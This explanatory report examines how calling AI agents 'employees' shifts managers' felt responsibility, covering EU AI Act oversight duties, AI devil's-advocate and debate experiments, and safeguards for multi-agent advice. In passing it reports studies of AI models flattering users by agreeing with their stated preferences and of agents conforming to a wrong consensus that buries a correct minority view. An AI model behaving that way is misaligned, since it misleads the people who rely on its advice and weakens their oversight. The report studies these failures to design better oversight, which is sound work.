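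Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, by industry and by company size, and looked at four outcomes each time, for 16 tests in all. About one of these would be significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.003, which even the result on requests for review narrowly misses.

The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers had planned to compare these companies.

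There are also reasons to take the result seriously. The researchers' theory predicts it, since a job title should mean more where the company treats the job as real. The pattern did not appear in any of the other ways they divided the managers. Company size does not seem to explain it either. Large companies put agents on their charts more often, but the label shifted responsibility less in large companies than in small ones.

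Wiles and colleagues repeated the analysis with the human employee as the baseline and found the same differences between the two kinds of company. This check adds less than it seems to because it is the same regression with a different baseline, so the estimates and their standard errors are identical to the originals.

The regression also pools the tool and human groups when it estimates how companies with agents on their organisation charts differ from others, so the 16% drop is not a direct comparison of the AI employee with the AI tool inside those companies. That comparison would probably give a somewhat smaller drop, since managers there already did worse than managers elsewhere when the AI was labelled a tool.

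Companies were not randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, and those that did also encouraged AI more in other ways, so taking the agents off the chart might not restore careful checking. There is fairly good evidence that the label leads some managers to ask for more help, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them check less carefully. Both findings need to be replicated with more managers from companies that list agents on their charts.

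BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a study of over 1,200 managers found 18% fewer errors, but it doesn't mention that this drop appeared only in a subgroup.

### Passing the buck or asking for help

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the extra requests for review amount to "people sort of passing the buck". Emma Wiles similarly said in an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) that managers don't necessarily think the work is good, but feel that it's "already not my job".

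The data also fit a kinder explanation, that some managers may simply have realised they had missed a lot of errors. Managers in these companies caught only about 37% of the errors under the tool label and about 30% under the employee label, so most of them would have gained tickets by asking for help. The researchers found that the employee label made managers in these companies more likely to make the right choice under the ticket rule.

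A rough calculation shows what the extra reviews might achieve. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors, independently of the first. Under the tool label, half of the managers ask for a review, and under the employee label 72% do. The share of errors that someone catches is then:

AI tool: 0.50 × 0.37 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.63 × 0.63) = 0.49

AI employee: 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.72 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.63) = 0.49

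The finished documents would be equally good, but colleagues would have to do 72 second reviews for every 100 managers instead of 50. If the second reviewers also thought of the author as an AI employee and caught only 30% of errors, the total share caught would drop to 45%. The calculation assumes that asking for help is unrelated to how many errors a manager has missed, which is probably not quite true.

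### Felt and enforceable responsibility

Felt responsibility is the share of the blame that people believe is theirs. Enforceable responsibility is the share they can be held to account for, for example through a warning, a lost bonus or a lawsuit. With human staff, both can shift together from a manager to an employee. A manager who blames Alex for a faulty budget can retrain or discipline Alex.

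An AI agent can't be held responsible for its work. When the AI was labelled an employee, managers in companies with agents on their organization charts assigned it about 27 of the 100 points of responsibility and kept about 42 for themselves. The company still has to hold people responsible for all 100 points, though some of them feel that part of it isn't theirs. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge".

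One manager said that the company would not penalise an AI for a mistake, but that the fault was "not on you as a human" either. Another, whom Krass quotes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, described how colleagues discuss errors by an agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question can be useful if it reveals a fault in Kevin's instructions, but it can also end the discussion before anyone asks who approved Kevin's work.

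People who expect to answer for a judgement tend to examine it more carefully. A manager who feels only partly responsible may therefore approve more mistakes, and the approval on record will still be the manager's.

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) gives seemingly opposite advice, that companies should treat agents more like employees. By this, Fuller means giving agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, with humans responsible for oversight. A company can do all of this without giving the software a name and a place on the organization chart.

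Calling the AI an "employee" also brought little benefit in the experiment. It did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or spend time learning about it, although it raised the share who felt comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to about 69%.

### Several agents with job titles

Wiles and colleagues gave each manager a single AI employee, so we can only infer how several would affect a manager. The sales director in the earlier example is choosing between two finalists for regional sales manager. Suppose the company's organization chart now lists three agents, a "finance analyst", a "talent partner" and a "sales strategist", along with a "chief of staff" that combines their work.

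If the new manager fails, the director can blame any of four agents. Perhaps the talent partner misjudged the references, or the chief of staff left out a warning. Each explanation may be true, and each makes the director's own part look smaller. Each extra agent probably would not take another 9 points of responsibility from the director, since four would then take most of the 51 points that managers in such companies keep when the AI is labelled a tool. But even a small extra shift would widen the gap between the responsibility assigned to the agents and the share that can be enforced against them, which stays at zero however many there are.

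The word "team" could hide part of the gap. In the experiment, managers gave their team 35 points when the author was a human employee and 21 when it was an AI tool. Those points went to people who could answer for the work. A director whose team consists mostly of agents might still feel that "the team" is responsible, even though few of its members can be held responsible.

With several agents, it is also easier to believe that somebody has already checked the work. If the chart includes a "compliance reviewer", the director may count its approval as the second review, which managers in the experiment requested from another person. But an agent that runs on the same model as the others is likely to miss some of the same errors. If the second reviewer found no new errors, the share caught in the calculation above would stay at 30%.

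The effect could also be weaker than this suggests. In Zhong's thesis, described earlier, giving an adviser a senior role had no significant effect on people's decisions. A director who coordinates four agents may feel more like the person in charge. Whatever the agents' titles, the director may also check their work badly because there are four of them to oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

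### Where European law puts responsibility

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the deployer as the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the deployer is the director's company.

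The official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output
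- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The article mentions automation bias in particular for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as advisory agents do.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of companies that deploy high-risk AI systems. A company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and companies must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

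Neither article holds the AI system at all responsible, whatever its job title, or places responsibility mainly on the individual manager. If the director had no training, or no real authority to reject the agents' choice, the company has failed in its duty. A director can hardly override four agents if the company has allowed only ten minutes per candidate. The articles' view is a useful correction to the experiment, in which managers assigned themselves by far the largest share of the responsibility and leaders only about 5 points in 100.

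These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support this.

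### Which management decisions the rules cover

The Act covers many decisions about people at work, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and evaluating staff, and allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits (Recital 57).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, add examples, some of which are in the table. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

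| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for a recruiter who can override the ranking | Scheduling interviews |
| Sorting applicants into risk levels after background checks | Confirming a professional licence in an official register |
| Giving the best shifts to the workers with the best ratings | Suggesting busy areas to couriers, who can ignore the advice without penalty |
| Dividing a law firm's cases according to associates' behaviour | Suggesting flights and hotels for business trips |

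A system that ranks the two finalists would therefore be high-risk, even though the director has the final say. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and that this oversight does not exempt them from the classification.

The furniture retailer's choice between Leeds and Bristol would probably fall outside these rules, even if it involved more money, and so would the booking company's price cut. For such decisions, enforceable responsibility depends mostly on company rules, contracts and other laws. But a choice of location could become high-risk if the agents also ranked individual shop managers to decide which shop to close.

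It is harder to tell whether a general business adviser counts as high-risk. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On this reading, a product like Open Executive, which has a specialist for "people", could count as high-risk in the EU if users could foreseeably ask it whom to hire. A company that sets up an ordinary adviser to rank applicants may also take on the provider's duties.

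### One system, several agents

Articles 14 and 26 refer throughout to "the high-risk AI system", as though a person were watching one machine, but the rules can still cover a team of agents. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, even if those parts are agents that coordinate their actions. Parts can fall outside the rules only if they are separable, do purely procedural or preparatory work, and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

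This closes a loophole. In the hiring team, one agent might only extract facts from the two applications and never recommend anyone. The Commission accepts that a system that only organises information from CVs is not high-risk by itself. But an agent that decides which facts the other agents see contributes to the choice of candidate, so it should count as part of the high-risk system.

It is less clear whether the duties would reduce the combined influence of several agents. Suppose all four agents in the hiring example favour the first candidate. To interpret this correctly, the director needs to know that the agents run on one model and have read the same references. One could sensibly read the duty to make output interpretable as requiring the provider to disclose this, but Article 14 doesn't mention agreement between agents or the errors they share.

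The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest protection. It requires only that the overseer can stay aware of the problem, which is hard for a regulator to check. Awareness may not help much, since warnings did not protect people from the biased autocomplete tool described earlier. A director who knows about automation bias can still mistake four matching recommendations for strong evidence.

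The power to override works best on output that the overseer can see. In the Anthropic trial, the agent's influence came mostly from its earlier choices of measure and method. If an agent decides to compare the finalists by total revenue, the director could reverse that choice only if the system shows it. A system that displays one merged recommendation and a reject button might appear to satisfy the article, even though the director has had no chance to question the measure.

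*The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* (appliedAI Institute) describes a human resources platform of connected applications, including one that screens CVs and another for video interviews. If a panel of such tools came from different makers, each maker could explain the limits of its own product but might not know how often the products make the same mistake. Only the employer would see all the recommendations side by side, and Article 26 doesn't explicitly require it to examine them together. If the employer's changes made it a provider, it would have to meet the design duties for the whole platform. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to divide responsibility in such cases.

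The duty to keep logs has a similar gap. Article 26 covers the records a system generates automatically but doesn't require the company to keep each agent's answer from before the merge. Without those answers, someone investigating a bad appointment can't tell whether the agents agreed independently or one of them persuaded the rest.

The Act does require more than one human in one situation, when a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Extending this rule to hiring would give the director a colleague who formed a view independently. But managers in the experiment who asked for more reviews also tended to be in the group that caught fewer errors, so a second reviewer might lead the first to check less. The two would have to record their judgements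 before seeing each other's, and both would still be reading material prepared by the same agents.

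## Giving one agent the task of disagreeing

Human groups have long used a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. An AI agent can take this role without straining relations between colleagues. It also costs little to run, whereas a second human reviewer takes up a colleague's time. Whether people then make better decisions depends on what the agent argues against and how good its objections are.

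### Devil's advocates in group decisions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups read profiles of criminal defendants, saw a prediction program's recommendation, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It argued against the program's recommendation or against the view most of the group already held. In some groups it only raised three points at the start, and in others it kept replying as people talked.

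Only one of the four versions made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. That version argued against the program and replied throughout, and its groups scored 0.135 standard deviations higher. For a yes-or-no prediction, that is about 7 percentage points at most. The p-value was 0.047, which is weak evidence when four versions are compared. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

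None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the program when it was wrong. The researchers had trained the program on a biased sample, so it was right about only 37.5% of Black defendants with few earlier offences and 62.5% of other defendants. Groups most needed an objector when judging these Black defendants, but most of the gain came from the other cases. The agent had the program's recommendations but no information about its training data, so it couldn't identify where the program was less accurate.

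Most workload ratings hardly changed. The groups with the most successful version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, and rated their own performance the lowest.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues found a much larger gain in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). In their experiment, 414 people in groups of three chose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so the group had to pool its facts to find the right answer. A GPT-5 facilitator, which did not know the candidates' ratings, could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, with no difference in workload. The facilitator did not recommend a candidate, so the experiment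 did not measure reliance on AI advice.

The devil's advocate never worked alone, so its share of this gain is unknown. Groups with the facilitator also sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous. The facilitator may therefore have helped partly by making it easier for members who knew the answer to persuade the others, which is useful but nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose.

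Managers also work in hierarchies. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) imitated a hierarchy with 96 people in South Korea. In each group, three "seniors" and a "junior" discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and the seniors had a say in the junior's bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. After every eight messages, an agent questioned the majority's view.

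Juniors rated the experience 4.9 out of 7 with the agent and 3.8 without it, and their mental effort did not change significantly. But the final decisions stayed largely the same, and across the experiment about 80% of them matched the seniors' preference. An objector can therefore make a discussion feel fairer without affecting its outcome. Because there was no correct answer, the study can't show whether the seniors should have listened.

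A manager who decides alone is closer to the participants in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students who were asked to redesign a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. For some students, an agent argued against the proposal from the point of view of residents, city staff and others with a stake in it. Others read written steps for thinking through the same conflicts, and the rest reflected without help. The agent and the written steps both led to more reconsideration and more improvements than unaided reflection. Students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas, but a company might get much of the benefit from a page of good questions. The study did not measure whether the designs would have worked better.

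### Debate before a human judge

A devil's advocate attacks one position, whereas in a debate two agents argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They reasoned that lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single agent argues for the side the experimenter assigns. In most experiments that side is wrong half the time. An ordinary business adviser chooses its own side and should be right more often, so these comparisons probably exaggerate what a company would gain by replacing one adviser with a debate.

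The best-known early result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists this among several experiments with the same result. The debaters in the 2024 study could read a text that the judge could not see, much as agents may have read a market report that the manager hasn't. The study also found that a stronger single adviser won more agreement from judges but made them less accurate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, presumably because each could expose the other's weak points.

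Later work extended the comparison to claims people already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after questioning two opposed GPT-4o debaters than after questioning one assigned adviser.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short statements. The table shows the percentage of people who picked the true statement out of two.

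| What people received | Before | After the debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41 | 58 | |
| One adviser with an assigned side | 51 | 49 | |
| A debate, then discussion with other people | 52 | 63 | 62 |
| A debate, then discussion with two AI agents | 50 | 54 | 57 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. That group started below 50%, so its score would also have risen if people had simply become unsure enough to guess. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 members, too few to show that a final score of 58% is better than guessing. Still, accuracy rose after all three debates, whereas the single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate.

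Debate was less reliable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. So if a reporting agent judges the debate and passes on only the winner, the manager may lose the benefit. A short summary of both cases would let the manager judge instead.

Debate has also failed to help people. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary business advice by using an adviser with its own view. The 192 participants answered difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language with help from GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half was 73% accurate and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. Participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's own answers.

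When the model was wrong, people who read the arguments moved less towards its answer. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so this had little effect on the overall score.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on human groups gives a reason to doubt the value of assigned objections. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which people considered how much compensation to award. In two of the conditions, one group member argued for a much higher sum than the others did. Participants believed either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The member made the same arguments in both conditions, but the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

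In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions, and varied whether the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Sincere dissent again stimulated better thinking. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

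It isn't obvious that an agent can disagree sincerely, but it can disagree without being told to, which is a practical equivalent. Suppose the furniture retailer asks five agents separately to choose between Leeds and Bristol, and one chooses Bristol without being told to object. Its choice is evidence for Bristol, because it could have chosen Leeds. An agent told to argue for Bristol would have done so in any case, so only its reasons are evidence.

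As the earlier calculation showed, a 4–1 vote for Leeds is wrong about 7% of the time if the advisers are independent and each right 70% of the time. If the fifth adviser was told to disagree, only the other four votes count, and Leeds is wrong about 3% of the time. A retailer who can't tell whether the objection is genuine or assigned may give it too much weight or too little. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, the dissenting votes that made people less likely to follow the majority were genuine.

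An agent may also argue less persuasively for a position it does not believe. This is the main finding of an earlier paper by Carro's group, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). An agent that favours Leeds may therefore make a poor case for Bristol.

People's beliefs about the source matter too. In another condition of Lee and colleagues' experiment, the junior could send objections privately to the agent, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know that these objections came from a person with a different view. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors felt less safe disagreeing than they did without any AI (3.2 versus 4.3 out of 7).

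This suggests that a sincere objection loses its force if the audience takes it for a machine's routine output, although the study did not test the same objections under a human name. A clearer test would show managers the same objection from an agent and vary only whether they believed someone had told the agent to object. On present evidence, a company should look for disagreement among agents that answered freely before assigning one to disagree.

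### When an objector makes things worse

A weak objection can be worse than none, because the manager may dismiss it and then feel that the plan has survived a challenge. If the objector warns that "market conditions in Leeds may change", the retailer can easily dismiss the warning, since it is equally true of Bristol. Nemeth's participants similarly strengthened their original view in response to a devil's advocate. Some of Chiang and colleagues' groups stopped listening when the agent repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had.

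*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a related problem in AI judges working on code and logic tasks. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its claims. In the pairings where debate did not help, the judge did far less checking of its own once a critic had joined. A manager might also check less, assuming that the objector has already looked for mistakes. One independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so further rounds of argument may add little insight for the time they take to read.

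False balance is the opposite problem. If the evidence clearly favours Leeds, an equally long and polished case for Bristol makes the choice look closer than it is. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers gave less accurate probabilities than those who had not. The others mostly trusted the model, which was sensible because it was usually right.

Whether an objector helps depends on how often the advice is right to begin with. For a choice between two options:

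net gain = (1 − s) × b − s × a

Suppose an objecting agent leads the manager to reject 30% of the other agents' wrong recommendations and 10% of their right ones. If the other agents are right 60% of the time, the objector produces a net gain of 6 correct decisions in every 100. If they are right 90% of the time, it produces a net loss of 6. The break-even point is 75%. Unless the objector can say that it has found no serious problem, it will therefore do the most harm where the other agents are most reliable.

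The objector may also share the mistake it is supposed to find, as Ji's sceptic often did. If it has read only the market report that miscounts students, it can question the rents or competitors but will accept the population figure. Giving it a second source, such as the retailer's own delivery records, would probably help more than telling it to disagree more strongly.

A good objection can still be lost before the manager sees it. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical AI judges, a lone judge with the right belief gave up the correct answer during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. An agent assigned to disagree may also give up a correct objection if it has to keep discussing until the team agrees, so the manager should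 receive the objection as it was before the discussion.

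## A supplier decision with safeguards, worked through

A company could combine several safeguards, including making sure that a correct objection reaches the manager. To see what each would add, suppose a coffee machine maker needs 40,000 pumps a year and has offers from two suppliers, A and B. The plant manager will choose between them with advice from finance, operations, legal and procurement agents, and a reporting agent combines their work. No experiment has tested the full set of safeguards below.

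### One price difference, four endorsements

Supplier A charges 20 per pump and supplier B charges 21.50, but B is cheaper once freight and repairs are included. In a trial order of 500 pumps from A, 15 (3%) failed, while 1% of B's pumps have failed. Each failure costs 60 to repair under warranty.

| Cost per year | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 800,000 | 860,000 |
| Freight | 40,000 | 10,000 |
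| Repairs | 72,000 | 24,000 |
| Total | 912,000 | 894,000 |

A careful buyer could defend using either the total cost or the purchase price. The total covers everything the company expects to pay, but it includes a forecast of A's repair bill based on one trial order. The purchase price is fixed by contract.

Without safeguards, all four specialist agents run on the same model, which tends to compare suppliers by purchase price. The finance agent reports that supplier A charges 60,000 less a year, and the procurement agent notes that A's offer is 7% lower. The operations agent finds that A's deliveries take longer, but concludes that the lower price would pay for extra stock. The legal agent finds that A's penalties for late delivery are weaker, but judges that the lower price makes up for this. The reporting agent then writes: "All four specialists recommend supplier A, which charges 60,000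 less a year."

That sentence is accurate, but the operations and legal agents both found something in B's favour and changed their recommendation only because of the 60,000. The four endorsements the manager sees all depend on that one figure.

If the model chooses purchase price in 90% of runs, all four agents will use it in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of reports. If each agent picked one of the two measures at random, all four would use purchase price in only 6% of reports.

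The table lists the changes the company could make, in the order the manager would meet them.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manager records criteria and a first view | First view tested, with mixed results; criteria only reasoned | A few minutes, perhaps some stubbornness |
| Agents do not see that view | Tested with one model and physicians | No early criticism of the manager's reasoning |
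| Agents answer separately | Tested on agents, not on managers | More computing |
| Facts come before recommendations | Only reasoned | A longer report |
| Manager answers a question about assumptions | Tested, no clear benefit | A minute or two |
| Report makes the strongest case for each option | Tested, with mixed results | False balance |
| Dissent and its source stay in the summary | Tested on summaries, not on managers | Extra software |
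| Report says which agents share a model | Only reasoned | One line of text |
| One person owns each agent's work | Only reasoned | Staff time |

### Writing down the criteria and a first view

Before reading any advice, the manager spends ten minutes writing down her criteria, which supplier she prefers and how sure she is. She writes that total yearly cost, including repairs, matters most, followed by the risk of stopping the production line. She leans towards supplier A and is 60% sure.

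The written criteria are probably the most useful safeguard. In the Anthropic trial described earlier, agents influenced analysts mainly through choices such as what to measure. A manager who has already decided to compare suppliers on total cost should be more likely to notice when a report uses purchase price instead. But the trial did not test written criteria, and its analysts often gave way even after taking a side.

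Evidence on recording a preference first is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see a customised GPT-4's diagnosis before giving their own or to answer first and then consult it. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. Answering first took about a minute longer per case.

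The trial doesn't isolate the effect of committing first, because physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the AI, which may have worsened the advice they received. The model alone also scored at least as well as the physicians it helped, so anything that moved them towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a manager whose agents lean towards one of two defensible options.

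Committing first may also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers accounted for who was right. This is a reason for the manager to write "leaning towards A, 60% sure" instead of "A".

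Recording a preference also does not keep the manager's judgement independent once she reads the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates, then moved on average 51% of the way towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible, as noted earlier. The best reason to record a preference is that the company can later compare it with her decision.

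### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for an AI to help with a decision. An adviser proposes an action that the person can accept or change, a coach comments on an action the person has drafted, and a delegate acts without asking. In the experiment, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game offered one kind of help, which players could ignore, and the same model provided all three kinds.

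Afterwards, 44% of players preferred the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none of them. Groups earned most with the delegate, but their advantage over groups without AI was not significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

Zhu and colleagues argue that people with an adviser or coach weakened good proposals by editing or ignoring them, but this explains only part of the pattern. Accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed by themselves, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games.

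The coach best matches the case of a manager who drafts a choice first, but players made little use of its comments. Only 30.5% changed their offer after reading them. When players had to accept or reject someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time, though the coach will sometimes have agreed with them. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took about ten seconds of that to reply. A manager with a week to choose a supplier might consider the advice more carefully.

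A delegate would sign the pump contract, and the manager would have to answer for a choice she had not made. In the redesigned process, she first writes her own draft, as she would with a coach, but the agents then advise on the original question without seeing it.

### Keeping the view from the agents

Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not do so reliably. Its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of 29 sampled cases when it had the physician's answers, and in 3% of 29 matched cases when it did not. The researchers made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in transcripts, but the difference is too large to dismiss. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier tests in which models agreed more often with users who stated their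 beliefs at the start.

Telling the agents to ignore the manager's preference is therefore not enough. The software has to withhold it from them, along with any memory of earlier chats in which she praised A. The agents do need her criteria, and these can reveal her preference. "Total cost including repairs" is fairly neutral, but "keeping our good relationship with the supplier" would point to A if the company had never bought from B.

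The drawback is that the agents can't criticise her reasoning at this stage, but she can show it to them after they submit their answers.

### Separate answers and a sheet of facts

Each agent now submits a recommendation, the cost measure it used and its main reason before reading the other agents' submissions, because agents readily conform to one another, as earlier sections described. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) estimates that, across six sets of medical questions, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 4.7% of the audits, ranging from 2.6% to 6.4%.

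The agents can still exchange messages afterwards to check one another's figures. But answering separately does not correct a bias that all four agents already share. If the manager had not specified total cost, they might all have judged the suppliers by purchase price, even without communicating.

The manager then receives the cost table before any recommendation, with a source for each figure and the result under both measures. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies for overreliance that get people to consider the evidence themselves from those that explain the AI or its confidence. The table is of the first kind, but it also frames the decision, because somebody has to choose the rows. Without the repairs row, it would favour A as much as a recommendation of A would.

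Below the table, the manager could answer a question that makes her think about the advice before she accepts it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and the rest got no questions.

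People given assumption questions accepted flawed work less often than people given what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people given no questions. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumption group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45). The abstract's claim that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore overstates the results. The questions did not noticeably increase people's workload, so asking one does little harm, but the company shouldn't rely on it.

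### Keeping dissent in the summary

Language models tend to lose disagreement when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions, and found that they consistently under-represented minority views.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, found a partial remedy in tests on film reviews. They first recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, then combined the verdicts with a fixed formula, and then had a model write the summary. This worked more consistently across models than letting the model settle disagreements as it wrote. A few strong models, including GPT-5, did reasonably well without it.

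The formula would not suit the supplier decision, because it turns opposing verdicts into a compromise and the manager needs to know which agents disagreed. Its useful part is that it records the positions first. Ordinary code could copy each agent's recommendation and reason into the report, so that the reporting agent writes the introduction but can't leave out any agent's view. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter system, which publishes a summary only if it can trace the content to its sources, and otherwise produces a "Divergence Report" that lists the conflicting positions and the missing evidence.

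*Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that in tests with three agents, the vote split 2–1 on 39.1% of questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. The majority was still the better choice, but an objection that is right a quarter of the time deserves a few lines in the report. Asking a language model to decide when to overturn the majority lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points, which is a reason for the reporting agent to show a split instead of resolving it.

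The report also gives the strongest case for each supplier in up to 150 words. Experiments on debate gave mixed support for this. To avoid the false balance described in the previous section, the report should state how many agents chose each supplier without being told to.

### Labels and owners

The manager sees a one-line note that all four agents run on the same model and have read the same supplier file. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment suggests that people allow for overlap between sources better when they can easily see it, but it did not test labels on AI agents.

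Checking the advice with models from other makers has more direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. The comparison group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

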